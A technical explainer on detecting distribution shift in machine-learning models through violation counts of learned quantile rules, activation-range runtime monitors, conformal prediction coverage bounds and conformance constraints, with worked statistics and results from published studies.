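Suppose 20 held-out batches contain 100 boxes each, with 3,600 checks and an average of 90 violations per batch. If the counts were binomial, their standard deviation would be 9.4, and nearly all batches would have between about 71 and 109 violations. If the observed standard deviation is instead 25, φ̂ is about 7 and the usual range is roughly 40 to 140. Twenty batches give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and its true value could be anywhere from about 19 to 37.

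Millstein and Volfson prove that treating unequal violation probabilities as equal can only make the binomial variance too large. Rules with different violation rates therefore don't cause the underestimate that correlated rules do.

With more batches, the engineer can skip the formula and rank the new count among the old ones. If nothing has changed, the chance that a new count exceeds all of 99 baseline counts is at most 1 in 100. This holds however the rules are correlated, as long as the batches are independent and drawn in the same way.

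### Predictions that break rules without a shift

The baseline count can be far from the expected count because it is based on predictions rather than correct answers. The heart-disease rules are an extreme case. FT-Transformer, a neural network for data in tables, predicted which patients in a batch of 4,096 had cardiovascular disease. A batch of correct answers should break about 8 of the 400 rules. The network's predictions broke 389 on average, although all the patients came from a single dataset.

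The network performed reasonably well. Its AUC was 80.1%, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 80% of the time.

Naik and colleagues suggest that the count is high because the heart-disease task has 200 rules per class, compared with 20 in the image task, so each misclassification can contribute to more violations. Having more rules would explain a larger number of violations but not a larger share, and the heart-disease predictions broke 97% of their rules, while the image predictions broke 13%.

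Another explanation is that the network's predictions are more regular than the labels. Blood pressure and cholesterol don't fully predict who has heart disease, so patients with similar measurements often have different labels. A network that gives each patient the more likely answer removes much of this variation. The SQRL experiments did not test this inference, but a hypothetical example shows how it would work.

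Among 1,000 patients, 300 have high blood pressure, and heart disease affects 225 of them and 275 of the other 700. The formula "if a patient has high blood pressure, the patient has heart disease" has an F1 score of 2 × 225 / (300 + 500), or 0.56, against the actual diagnoses. A network might predict the disease for 290 of the 300 and for 180 of the 700. The formula's score against these predictions is 2 × 290 / (300 + 470), or 0.75. In batches of 4,096 patients, chance moves the score against the actual diagnoses by only about 0.01, so the learned bounds would be about 0.54 and 0.59, and practically every batch of predictions would break the rule.

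Large batches make such rules very sensitive to small differences. If the predictions had an F1 score 0.05 above that of the labels, with the same spread, they would break the rule in over 99% of batches of 4,096 but only 13% of batches of 256. Batch size may explain part of the gap between the heart-disease and image results.

Research on bias amplification supports the explanation. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, describe a dataset of photographs in which the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on it was five times as likely to predict a woman as a man, so the share of women among cooks rose from 67% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The predictions would violate a batch rule on that share learned from the labels, even on unshifted data.

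Leino and colleagues also show that the most accurate possible classifier can have this skew. They analyse two classes whose features follow bell curves. If three quarters of cases belong to one class and the class averages are half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier predicts the larger class about 99% of the time, because the features barely distinguish the two. If the classes are equally common, it predicts each half the time, so there is no overall skew. But many F1 rules concern subgroups, such as patients with high blood pressure, in which one answer may still be much more common. If the classifier predicts disease too often in one subgroup and too rarely in another, the two skews can cancel in the total but still break rules about both subgroups.

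There is also evidence that some networks don't smooth out noise. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of cats as objects, then trained a network to separate animals from objects until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it called roughly 30% of cats objects, and the wrong labels had little effect on how it classified other animals. They found a similar match in AlexNet, an older image network with an accuracy of only 56.5% over 1,000 classes. It often mistook one breed for another, but it labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers when the true share was 22.4%. Rules learned from labels could fit the predictions of such networks quite well, even where many individual predictions are wrong.

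When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early or used regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting every detail of its training data, their models reproduced less of the noise and came closer to giving the most likely answer. Ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, did too. The explanation for the heart-disease count therefore depends on whether FT-Transformer had memorised its noisy training labels, but Naik and colleagues do not report its training error.

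It would be easy to test directly whether the regularity of the predictions causes the violations. The first step would be to count how many rules the correct labels break in the same test batches. A high count would mean that the bounds were at fault. The second step would be to replace each prediction with a random draw from the network's probabilities, so that a patient given a 70% chance of disease is labelled as ill 70% of the time. If the probabilities are accurate and the violations mostly disappear, the regularity of the predictions was the cause.

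Whatever the cause, a baseline from the model's own outputs already includes it. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a model's outputs on new data closely resembled its outputs on training data, even when neither resembled the labels. However, the baseline applies only to the model it was measured on. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found that the strength of amplification correlated with a model's accuracy, capacity, overconfidence and amount of training data, and could vary greatly during training. An engineer who retrains the model should therefore measure the baseline again.

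### What SQRL's counts measure

Naik and colleagues report violations "per sample" for five tasks, but "sample" means something different in almost every task. The last column gives the number of violations that correct answers would produce with δ = 0.02.

| Task | One sample | Rules | Violations per sample | Expected for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (KITTI) | one image | 252 | 7.80 | 0.72 per box |
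| Heart disease | 4,096 patients | 400 | 389.29 | 8 |
| Images | 256 photographs | 340 | 42.62 | 6.8 |
| Intensive care | one patient | 35 | 197.46 | up to 33.6 |
| Financial news | one sentence | 158 | 0.59 | 0.02 per rule that applies |

The paper describes these figures as the number of rules that the model violates on each sample. That can't be right for intensive care, where the figure is 197 but there are only 35 rules. The researchers must have counted individual values. Each patient's record has 35 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 1,680 values. If the program checked all of them, the violation rate was 11.8%, nearly six times the nominal rate. If it checked only the values that SAITS had filled in, the rate was higher because there were fewer checks.

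Part of the explanation for this result may be that some bounds coincide with common values. DebugML prints the rule for the Glasgow Coma Score as 3 ≤ score < 15, yet 15 is the normal score of a fully conscious patient. For such a patient, an almost perfect estimate of 15.02 breaks the rule, while a less accurate estimate of 14.5 satisfies it. Filling gaps with typical values doesn't explain the result, because a network that does this should avoid the extremes and break fewer rules than real measurements do.

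In the driving task, it is unclear whether two cars that break the same rule in one image count as one violation or two. The difference is small at low violation rates. If each rule counted only once per image, reaching 7.80 would take about twelve correct cars rather than eleven boxes.

A driving rule starts from the label and bounds a statistic, while a news rule starts from a sentence's scores and requires a label. A sentence can therefore break a news rule only if its scores are within the rule's ranges. For this reason, the 578 violations in 969 sentences, about 0.6 per sentence, can't be compared with 2% of all 158 rules, which would be 3.2 per sentence. If δ is the share of sentences within a rule's ranges that have a different label from the one it requires, 0.6 is the nominal count for a sentence to which about 30 rules apply. The paper doesn't report how many rules applied to each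 sentence.

The mismatch in batch numbers also affects what the counts mean. Dividing the totals by the averages gives 67 batches for heart disease and 181 for images. The paper's appendix lists these as the numbers of training batches, and lists only 6 and 9 test batches. Either the appendix swaps the labels, or the researchers counted violations on training data, or they used the wrong divisor for the averages.

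Swapped labels seem the most likely explanation for the images. The test set, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, is enough for 195 separate batches of 256, while the roughly 9,600 photographs used to learn the rules are enough for only 37. The heart-disease data don't show whether labels were swapped, because 67 batches of 4,096 would reuse patients many times in either set. If the averages are correct, 97% and 13% of the rules were broken, whichever set the batches came from. If the totals are correct but come from 6 and 9 batches, the averages would be 4,347 and 857. Those are far more than the number of rules, so this is possible only if the researchers counted something other than broken rules.

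Violation counts from different tasks can't be ranked against one another. The 389 violations for heart disease and the 0.59 for financial news come from different numbers of checks and different sample sizes, and a violation means something different in each task. Converting the counts to rates corrects only for the number of checks, because the rate for a batch rule also depends on the batch size.

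A useful comparison sets a new violation count against a baseline from the same model, with the same rules, counting method and number of checks. For a detector, this means counting violations per box rather than per image. The count per image roughly doubles from KITTI to Cityscapes, but Cityscapes images contain nearly four times as many people and vehicles, so the count per box may be lower.

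## How does an input shift change the violation rate, and when does a rise reveal a shift?

An input shift can change a quantile rule's violation rate no more than it changes the distribution of the statistic, and a short proof gives the exact limit.

Let P be the distribution of the statistic before the shift and Q its distribution afterwards. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of values:

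D(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|, with the maximum over all sets S.

The values outside the rule's bounds are one such set, A. The old violation rate is P(A) and the new one is Q(A), so

|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ D(P, Q).

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It equals half the area between the two density curves, which is also the smallest share of outputs that must change to turn one distribution into the other.

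The same proof works for inputs. If the model and the rule stay fixed and each input gives one output, the inputs that lead to violations form a fixed set. The violation rate is the probability of that set, so it can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. For example, if fog replaces 5% of a camera's usual images, a rule with a violation rate of 2% can rise to at most 7%.

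The bound also gives the smallest shift in the outputs that could produce a given rise in the violation rate. In the hypothetical night drive described earlier, 12% of the predicted boxes broke the length rule, compared with 2% by day. If these are the true rates, the total variation distance between the two distributions of box length is at least 0.10. A rise too large to be chance shows that the distribution of outputs has changed, and if nobody has altered the model or its settings, the inputs must have changed too.

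The bound protects batch rules much less, because a small shift in individual inputs can produce a large shift in batches. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is of a kind that never occurred in training. The distance between the old and new patient distributions is then 0.001, but 98% of batches of 4,096 contain at least one new patient. The distance between the old and new batch distributions can therefore be as large as 0.98, and the bound then allows almost any change in the violation rate.

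### A worked example

Suppose the statistic follows a normal distribution and the bounds leave out 1% in each tail. The bounds then lie 2.33 standard deviations either side of the mean. The table shows how various shifts change the violation rate.

| Change in the statistic | Total variation distance | New violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 0.20 | 3.6% |
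| Mean rises by one standard deviation | 0.38 | 9.3% |
| Mean rises by two standard deviations | 0.68 | 37% |
| Spread doubles | 0.32 | 24% |
| Spread halves | 0.32 | 0.0003% |
| Mean rises by one standard deviation, spread falls by 35% | 0.48 | 2.0% |

The violation rate usually changes by much less than the bound allows. Raising the mean by half a standard deviation moves a fifth of the distribution, but mostly in the middle, where values satisfy the rule, so the violation rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

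Doubling and halving the spread are equally large shifts by total variation distance, but doubling makes violations twelve times as common, while halving nearly eliminates them. A shift can therefore lower the violation rate. This could happen if a model defaults to typical values when it can't interpret its inputs.

In the last row, nearly half of the distribution has moved but the violation rate is unchanged, so an unchanged rate is not evidence that the distribution has stayed the same. Counting violations separately in each tail would help detect this shift, since practically all of them are now above the upper bound.

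### Testing for a rise

Suppose a rule has a true violation rate of 2% and is checked on 1,000 independent outputs. The expected number of violations is 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4. A count of 36 is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact binomial probability of 36 or more violations is about 0.07%, so chance is a poor explanation.

A rise of half a standard deviation in the mean would also produce 36 violations on average. An alarm set at 32 violations goes off in fewer than 1% of batches with no shift and in about 79% of batches with that shift.

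The evidence is weaker if the bounds come from a small training set, because the rule's true violation rate might not have been 2% even before any shift. With bounds set from 999 training values, the probability of 36 or more violations in 1,000 unshifted outputs is about 1.5%, twenty times what it would be if the true rate were exactly 2%. Comparing the new count with a measured baseline count, rather than with δ, avoids most of this problem.

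A fall in violations can reveal a shift just as well as a rise can. If the true rate without a shift is 2%, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 outputs is about two in a billion, so a test for falls as well as rises would easily detect a halved spread. In 100 outputs, however, there is a 13% chance of seeing no violations even without a shift, so detecting a fall takes a larger sample than detecting a big rise.

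A violation count also discards most of the information in the statistic. If the statistic's mean shifts by half a standard deviation, its average over 1,000 outputs moves by 16 standard errors, but the violation count moves by only 3.7 of its own standard deviations. An engineer who can store the statistic's values should also compare their averages and spreads.

### Many rules, related outputs and repeated looks

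Testing each of SQRL's 252 driving rules at the 1% level should produce two or three false alarms per batch on average. The Bonferroni correction tests each rule at the 0.01/252 level instead, which raises the number of violations needed for an alarm in 1,000 outputs from 32 to 41. This makes each test less sensitive, so the shift of half a standard deviation sets off a given rule's alarm in about 24% of batches instead of 79%.

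The alternative is to add up the violations of all the rules and test the total. This works well when a shift breaks many rules slightly and badly when it breaks one rule a lot. With 36 rules and 1,000 boxes, the total might average 720 with a standard deviation of 65. If one rule's violations rise from 20 to 93, the increase is more than 16 standard deviations of that rule's own count but barely more than one standard deviation of the total.

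*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) uses separate checks for this reason. Its monitor, a small hardware circuit, tracks eight numbers computed from a network's input, internal activity and output. To keep the false-alarm rate within a limit α, each number gets quantile bounds that exclude α/8 of normal cases (0.125% if α is 1%). The circuit flags a case if any of the eight numbers is out of bounds. The share of cases flagged can't exceed α on the data used to set the bounds, however the numbers are correlated.

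When outputs are related, even a single rule's violation count varies more. If the 1,000 outputs are 100 images with ten boxes each, and violations within an image have a correlation of 0.3, the variance formula for overlapping rules gives a standard deviation of 8.5 instead of 4.4. A count of 36 is then only 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The effect is stronger in video, where one oddly shaped van can break the same rule in hundreds of consecutive frames.

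Finally, a monitoring system runs its test repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent batches. If each batch covers ten minutes of driving, 100 batches take less than 17 hours.

A running score avoids this by spreading a single false-alarm allowance over the whole stream. For δ = 0.02, the score starts at 1, doubles with every violation, and shrinks by a factor of 0.96/0.98 with every output that satisfies the rule. These factors compare how probable each event is at a violation rate of 4% and at a rate of 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the expected score stays at 1 forever:

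0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a score that is never negative and keeps an expected value of 1 has at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching 100, so the engineer can check it after every output and raise the alarm at 100. The score takes roughly 900 outputs to reach 100 at a violation rate of 3.6%, and roughly 110 at 9.3%.

The guarantee still requires that each output has at most a 2% chance of a violation whatever came before it, and related outputs break this requirement. The score also drifts towards zero before a shift, so a shift that begins late takes longer to detect. Factories have long used a version called the CUSUM chart, which keeps the score at 1 or above. This removes the extra delay but makes false alarms certain in the long run. The threshold only controls how far apart they are. With a threshold of 100,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at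 least 100,000 outputs.

### Monitors that watch a network's activations

Researchers have applied the same idea inside neural networks. A neuron's activation is the number it passes to the next layer. A program can record normal activations during training and flag new inputs that produce unusual ones. The statistic is then an internal value rather than a property of the output, but the reasoning about violation rates is the same.

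Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each ReLU neuron was on (its input was positive) or off (it output zero). For each class, their monitor stores the on-off patterns that correctly classified training images produced in a layer near the output. It flags a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons. They tested it on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on German traffic signs, where they built a monitor only for stop signs.

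| Images | Neurons allowed to differ | Share flagged | Wrong among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.7% | 11% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.0% | 22% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 32% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 33% | 10% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15% | 19% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.1% | 41% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.6% | 55% |

The digit network misclassified only 1.19% of its 10,000 validation images, so a flagged digit was much more likely than usual to be wrong. But most flags were false alarms. The strictest setting caught 82 of the 119 errors and raised 684 false alarms, while the loosest caught 19 and raised 41. The stop-sign figures rest on very little data. The percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which case the 55% in the last row would be 6 errors among 11 flagged images.

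All of these images came from the same source as the training data. Cheng and colleagues suggested that developers could detect a shift in the inputs from a growing number of unseen patterns, but they reported no figures for shifted inputs. Their table supplies the baseline for such a test. With two neurons allowed to differ, 1,000 ordinary digits should produce about 6 flags.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) replaced the on-off patterns with ranges. Its program runs the training images through the network, clusters the correctly classified images of each class by their activations, and records each neuron's minimum and maximum within each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a prediction if the activations fall inside any box for the predicted class.

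Boxes take much less computation than stored on-off patterns. In the MNIST experiment, checking 10,000 images took about 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with patterns on one layer. The pattern method also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

To test detection, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and then showed them all of its classes. They used datasets of digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs. For MNIST with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging every box by 9% removed all the false alarms, but the monitor missed more inputs from the unknown classes. Adding the known classes' test images to the boxes also removed the false alarms, and often had little effect on detection of the unknown classes.

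A range set by the training minimum and maximum has no nominal violation rate, because no training value lies outside it, but order statistics can still be used to estimate the false alarms to expect. One neuron's range, set from n images, leaves out 2/(n + 1) of new images on average, so a box over d neurons leaves out at most 2d/(n + 1). This limit is 1.3% for 40 neurons and 6,000 images, and 17% for 84 neurons and 1,000 images. Dividing the images into clusters raises it further, which probably explains why the traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, needed coarser clusters and boxes enlarged by 10%. The actual rates may exceed these limits, because the network was fitted to the training images and may respond less predictably to new ones.

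Later work found that the main weakness of boxes was missed detections. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, built 480 monitors for one digit network, covering ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but the monitors missed many of the clothing pictures because the boxes were too large. Smaller clusters helped, though how much varied by class. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit network and usually the fourth layer from the end for a network trained on clothing, and they found no general rule for choosing.

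The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) attributes the problem to the shape of the boxes, showing that a single box can enclose activations far from any that occurred in training. If two neurons always rise and fall together in training, a box still accepts an input for which one is high and the other low. Separate bounds on a car's width and height can likewise accept an unrealistic combination of the two, which is why SQRL's rules on pairs of statistics are useful.

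Two recent monitors count violations instead of simply accepting or rejecting an input. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) gives each neuron a quantile range and scores an input by the number of neurons outside their ranges, so it counts violations of thousands of quantile rules. On twelve tabular datasets, its average AUC for telling abnormal cases from normal ones was at least 0.79, against 0.76 for the best of the other detectors. Ranges that ran from minimum to maximum, or slightly beyond, gave fewer false alarms than quantile ranges, but their AUC was no higher than 0.76, while the quantile ranges came close to 0.80. This result gives some support for letting rules tolerate exceptions.

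Hinkamp and colleagues also found that the method worked well on untrained networks with random weights. The count therefore seems to depend largely on how unusual an input is, and only partly on what the network has learned about its task.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) revived the boxes of 2019. The method counts how many activation summaries, taken from several layers, fall outside the nearest box for the predicted class. It detects new images much better when they look very different from the training images. For a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the AUC was 0.92 for collections that look very different, such as close-ups of textures, and 0.76 for images that resemble the training classes. At the threshold that caught 95% of the new images, the monitor falsely flagged 35%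 of ordinary images in the first case and 72% in the second.

Checking ranges in more layers did not always improve detection. In a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues first checked the layer just before the output, then added three earlier layers. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for images very different from the training data, but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for similar images. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which similar images share with the training data, so their ranges mostly added noise.

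No single monitor suits every shift. According to *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for comparing monitors, one method was the best at detecting random noise but the worst at detecting inverted images. Tuning a monitor for one kind of shift also affected its performance on others.

Hardware faults such as memory errors can also push activations out of range. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues placed quantile markers on as few as two layers to detect memory errors and corrupted inputs. At best, about 96% of the monitor's alarms were correct and it caught about 98% of the faults. A rise in violations is therefore evidence of an input shift only after an engineer has ruled out a damaged model.

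Sateesan and Dushku had similar success with damaged weights. Their monitor detected harmful corruption reliably over a series of inputs, and it flagged harmless corruption about as rarely as normal operation. But it could hardly distinguish unfamiliar images from normal ones when false alarms were limited to 1%. It tracks only eight numbers, while the other monitors use thousands of ranges. Its test was also harder than one scored by AUC, which averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates that would be intolerable in a car.

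A monitor can detect a lasting shift even if it can't reliably recognise individual shifted inputs. Suppose it flags 1% of normal inputs and 3% of shifted ones. It misses 97% of the shifted inputs, so it is nearly useless for deciding which predictions to reject. But 1,000 shifted inputs would produce about 30 flags, more than six standard deviations above the 10 expected from normal inputs. Sateesan and Dushku similarly distinguish lasting faults, which a monitor has many chances to detect, from one-off events, which it has only one chance to detect.

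### Coverage loss in conformal prediction

In a common version of conformal prediction for classifiers, a label's score is one minus the probability that the model gives it. The method computes the scores of the correct labels for a set of held-out images and finds the threshold that 90% of them do not exceed. For each new image, it returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the returned set contains the correct label about 90% of the time.

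When the prediction set misses the correct label, that label's score has broken a one-sided quantile rule with δ = 0.1. The coverage guarantee therefore fails under shift in the same way as any quantile rule, and the same bound applies. Coverage can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) starts from this bound.

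That still allows large losses. Correia and Louizos set a target of 90% and measured coverage on ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with added noise, fog and other corruptions) and iWildCam (wildlife-camera photographs). The last column gives the set size when the threshold comes from labelled images with the same shift.

| Images | Coverage | Labels per set | Labels per set needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
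| ImageNet-C, mildest corruption | 79% | 2.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet-C, medium corruption | 59% | 3.3 | 80 |
| ImageNet-C, worst corruption | 30% | 3.3 | 339 |
| iWildCam | 80% | 24 | 52 |

The fall to 30% means that the total variation distance between the scores was at least about 0.6. But someone without labels would have seen little of this, because the average set grew only from 2.7 labels to 3.3 between the mildest and the worst corruption, when it should have grown by more than 300 labels. A rule limiting set size could easily have held.

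In principle, an engineer could estimate the total variation distance and subtract it from the target coverage to get a lower bound. *C-GRPO* (2026) tries this with a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems at a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. However, the distance was estimated from three substitute features, including the share of questions the model solved and the overlap in wording. Two distributions can agree on these features and still differ in their scores, so the bound is only an estimate. Calculating the distance directly requires the densities of both distributions, which nobody has in practice.

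Correia and Louizos get round this by averaging. For a threshold t, let F_P(t) be the share of correct-label scores at or below t before the shift, and F_Q(t) the share afterwards. These are the old and new coverage, so the loss or gain at that threshold is |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|. As the target coverage runs evenly from 0 to 100%, the threshold runs through the held-out scores, spending most time where they are densest. The average change over all targets, which they call the total coverage gap Δ, therefore satisfies

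Δ ≤ ∫ p(t) |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt ≤ (max p) × W(P, Q),

where p is the density of the held-out scores. W is the Wasserstein distance from the theory of optimal transport. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For a single number such as a score, it equals the area between the two curves F_P and F_Q, so it is easy to compute from samples.

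F_Q still depends on the correct labels of the shifted images. Those labels are unknown, but the model has scored every possible label, and the correct one must be among them. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the correct label's score lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Taking the lowest score for every image gives a curve F_low that is never below F_Q, and taking the highest gives a curve F_high that is never above it. With the unknown curve trapped between two known ones, the triangle inequality gives a bound that needs no labels:

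Δ ≤ ½ ∫ p(t) [ |F_P(t) − F_high(t)| + |F_P(t) − F_low(t)| + F_low(t) − F_high(t) ] dt.

With many labels, this bound is almost uninformative because it is close to its worst possible value whether or not the images have shifted. Among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, so the highest score for any image is at least 0.999 and F_high is zero almost everywhere. Half the expression in brackets is then the larger of F_P and F_low. Averaged over the held-out scores, this is at least the average of F_P, which is one half. The total coverage gap can't exceed one half, even if coverage drops to zero at every target.

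Correcting for small samples weakens the bound further. With 300 labelled images and 300 shifted ones, the correction adds about 0.16 at 90% confidence. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that the bound can be loose. Their second version replaces the two extremes with a label drawn from the model's own probabilities and a label drawn at random. The resulting curves are closer together and usually enclose the true one, but they aren't guaranteed to.

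The bound is more useful as something to minimise. Correia and Louizos weighted the held-out images to make the bound as small as possible, then recalculated the threshold. With the second version, coverage rose from 30% to 84% under the worst corruption and from 80% to 88% on iWildCam. Under the mildest corruption, it overshot to 95%. They advise checking for a shift first, because the original threshold may work better without one.

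An average over all targets also gives little information about one particular rule. Because F_P and F_Q never decrease, a change of g at one target forces smaller changes at neighbouring targets, which add at least g²/2 to the total gap. The change at any single target is therefore at most √(2Δ), so a total gap of only 0.05 still allows a change of up to 32 percentage points at the rule's own target. Correia and Louizos derived a separate bound for a fixed target and found it too loose to be very useful unless the two enclosing curves lie close to the true one. For a quantile rule on correct answers with δ = 0.02, unlabelled data therefore give little indication of how far the violation rate has moved. A rule on predictions needs no such bound, because a program can count the violations directly.

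In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the model's predictions on the new data as stand-in labels. They prove lower bounds on coverage that depend on the classifier's loss on the original data and on a Wasserstein measure of the shift. On three image datasets, their method reduced the drop in coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The proof assumes a limit on how far the features of each class have moved, and checking that limit directly would require labels from the new data.

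## Do violation counts rise as accuracy falls?

A change in the violation rate shows that the distribution of a statistic has changed, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. Two groups of researchers measured both violations and accuracy on shifted data, and their results differ. For a model that predicts flight delays, violations and errors rose together. For a detector used on street scenes, violations doubled while the accuracy score rose, but they hardly changed when the score fell by more than half.

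### Conformance constraints

Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, learned rules about a model's inputs rather than its outputs. A conformance constraint sets bounds on a linear combination of the numerical columns in a table:

a ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≤ b.

This is much like a quantile rule with the weighted sum as its statistic, except that the bounds lie four standard deviations either side of the training mean. If the sum follows a normal distribution, about 0.006% of the training rows fall outside the bounds. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share to 1/16.

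The hard part is choosing the weights. Suppose a training table has two columns, x and y, and three rows: (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). Separate bounds on the columns would be about −1.2 to 5.2 for x and −1.6 to 5.6 for y. These would accept the row (0, 4), even though x and y are nearly equal in all the training rows. The difference x − y barely varies, so its bounds are about −0.8 and 0.8, and the new row's difference of −4 falls far outside them. Combinations that vary little therefore make the most sensitive rules.

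The program finds such combinations with a form of principal component analysis, which rewrites the columns of a table as uncorrelated combinations and ranks them by how much they vary. Analysts normally keep only the combinations that vary most, but Fariha and colleagues keep them all and give more weight to those that vary least. If the table also has categories, such as the month or a person's name, the program can learn separate bounds for each category.

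Their measure reflects how far rows fall outside the constraints rather than how many rows do. A row that lies a distance d outside the bounds of a combination with standard deviation σ scores 1 − e^(−d/σ), which is 0 at the bounds and approaches 1 far away. The row's overall score is a weighted average over all the constraints. An average score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that 28% of rows broke a rule.

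### Flight delays

The airline data list each flight's departure time, arrival time and duration. For daytime flights, arrival minus departure minus duration is close to zero. In four sample flights it was 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes. A fifth flight left at 22:30, landed at 06:10 and lasted 458 minutes, which gives −1,438. The table has no arrival dates, so the subtraction for this overnight flight is off by a day, or 1,440 minutes.

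Fariha and colleagues trained a linear regression on daytime flights from 2008 to predict how late each flight would arrive. They learned constraints from the same flights, leaving out the delay column, and then tested both on other flights:

| Flights | Average violation score | Mean absolute error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Training (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New daytime flights | 0.02% | 18.89 |
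| Overnight flights | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| Mixture of both | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The constraints did not use information about delays, yet the violation score was higher where the predictions were less accurate. The comparison has only two independent points, though, because the last row follows from the two above it. A mixture with 32% overnight flights would have an average score of 8.87% and an average error of 38.6 minutes.

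The researchers also took 1,000 flights from the mixture and sorted them by violation score. All the flights with high scores had large errors, and a few with low scores did too. About 320 of the 1,000 should be overnight flights, so this may show little more than the difference between daytime and overnight flights. A harder test would check whether, among overnight flights alone, those with higher scores have larger errors.

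### Why a broken regularity can cause errors

Fariha and colleagues explain the result with the idea of an unsafe tuple, where a tuple is one row of a table. A row t is unsafe if two models of the kind being trained fit the training data perfectly but give different answers for t. In symbols, if D is the training inputs and Y the correct answers, there are models f and g with

f(D) = g(D) = Y, but f(t) ≠ g(t).

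The training data give no reason to prefer f to g, so nobody can know which one the training procedure has produced.

For example, suppose we add 0.05 × (arrival − departure − duration) to any delay model's predictions. The new predictions differ from the originals by at most a quarter of a minute on the four sample daytime flights, but by 72 minutes on the overnight flight. The weight of 0.05 is hypothetical, but it produces errors about as large as those in the table.

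Fariha and colleagues prove that for any training set there is a constraint that a row breaks if and only if it is unsafe. The constraint is that all models that fit the training data agree on the row, which nearly restates the definition of a safe row. The theorem is most useful for linear models. The difference between two linear models is itself a linear combination of the columns, and if both models fit perfectly, that combination is zero on every training row. Principal component analysis finds such combinations. A large neural network can fit the training data in so many ways that practically every new row is unsafe, so the definition no longer separates risky inputs from ordinary ones. For noisy data, where no model fits perfectly, the researchers offer the same reasoning only as an intuition.

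The prediction for an unsafe row can also be correct. If the regression had put no weight on the regularity that overnight flights break, those flights would have raised the violation score without raising the error. Fariha and colleagues acknowledge that such false alarms can occur and that linear constraints can miss nonlinear regularities. Rules on inputs also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If a new security procedure delayed every flight by an hour, the inputs would still satisfy the constraints, but the predictions would be wrong.

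### Activity recognition and drift

In a second study, 15 people wore motion sensors on six parts of the body. Fariha and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the wearer from the readings. The training data covered lying, sitting and standing. The researchers then added increasing amounts of walking and running data to the test set. The average violation score and the loss of accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.99.

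The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost automatically from mobile readings having higher violation scores and lower accuracy than sedentary ones. Each test set mixed the two kinds of reading, and a mixture's average score and average accuracy both change linearly with its proportions. Apart from sampling noise, the two averages must therefore be perfectly correlated.

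Another experiment is more informative. The test data were all mobile (walking and running), and the researchers added increasing amounts of mobile data, which they describe as noise, to the *training* set. The constraints became looser and the classifier became more accurate, so violations and accuracy loss fell together, with a correlation of 0.82. Arithmetic did not guarantee this correlation, because the constraints and the classifier both changed at every step. However, the two measures had a common cause, the amount of mobile data in the training set.

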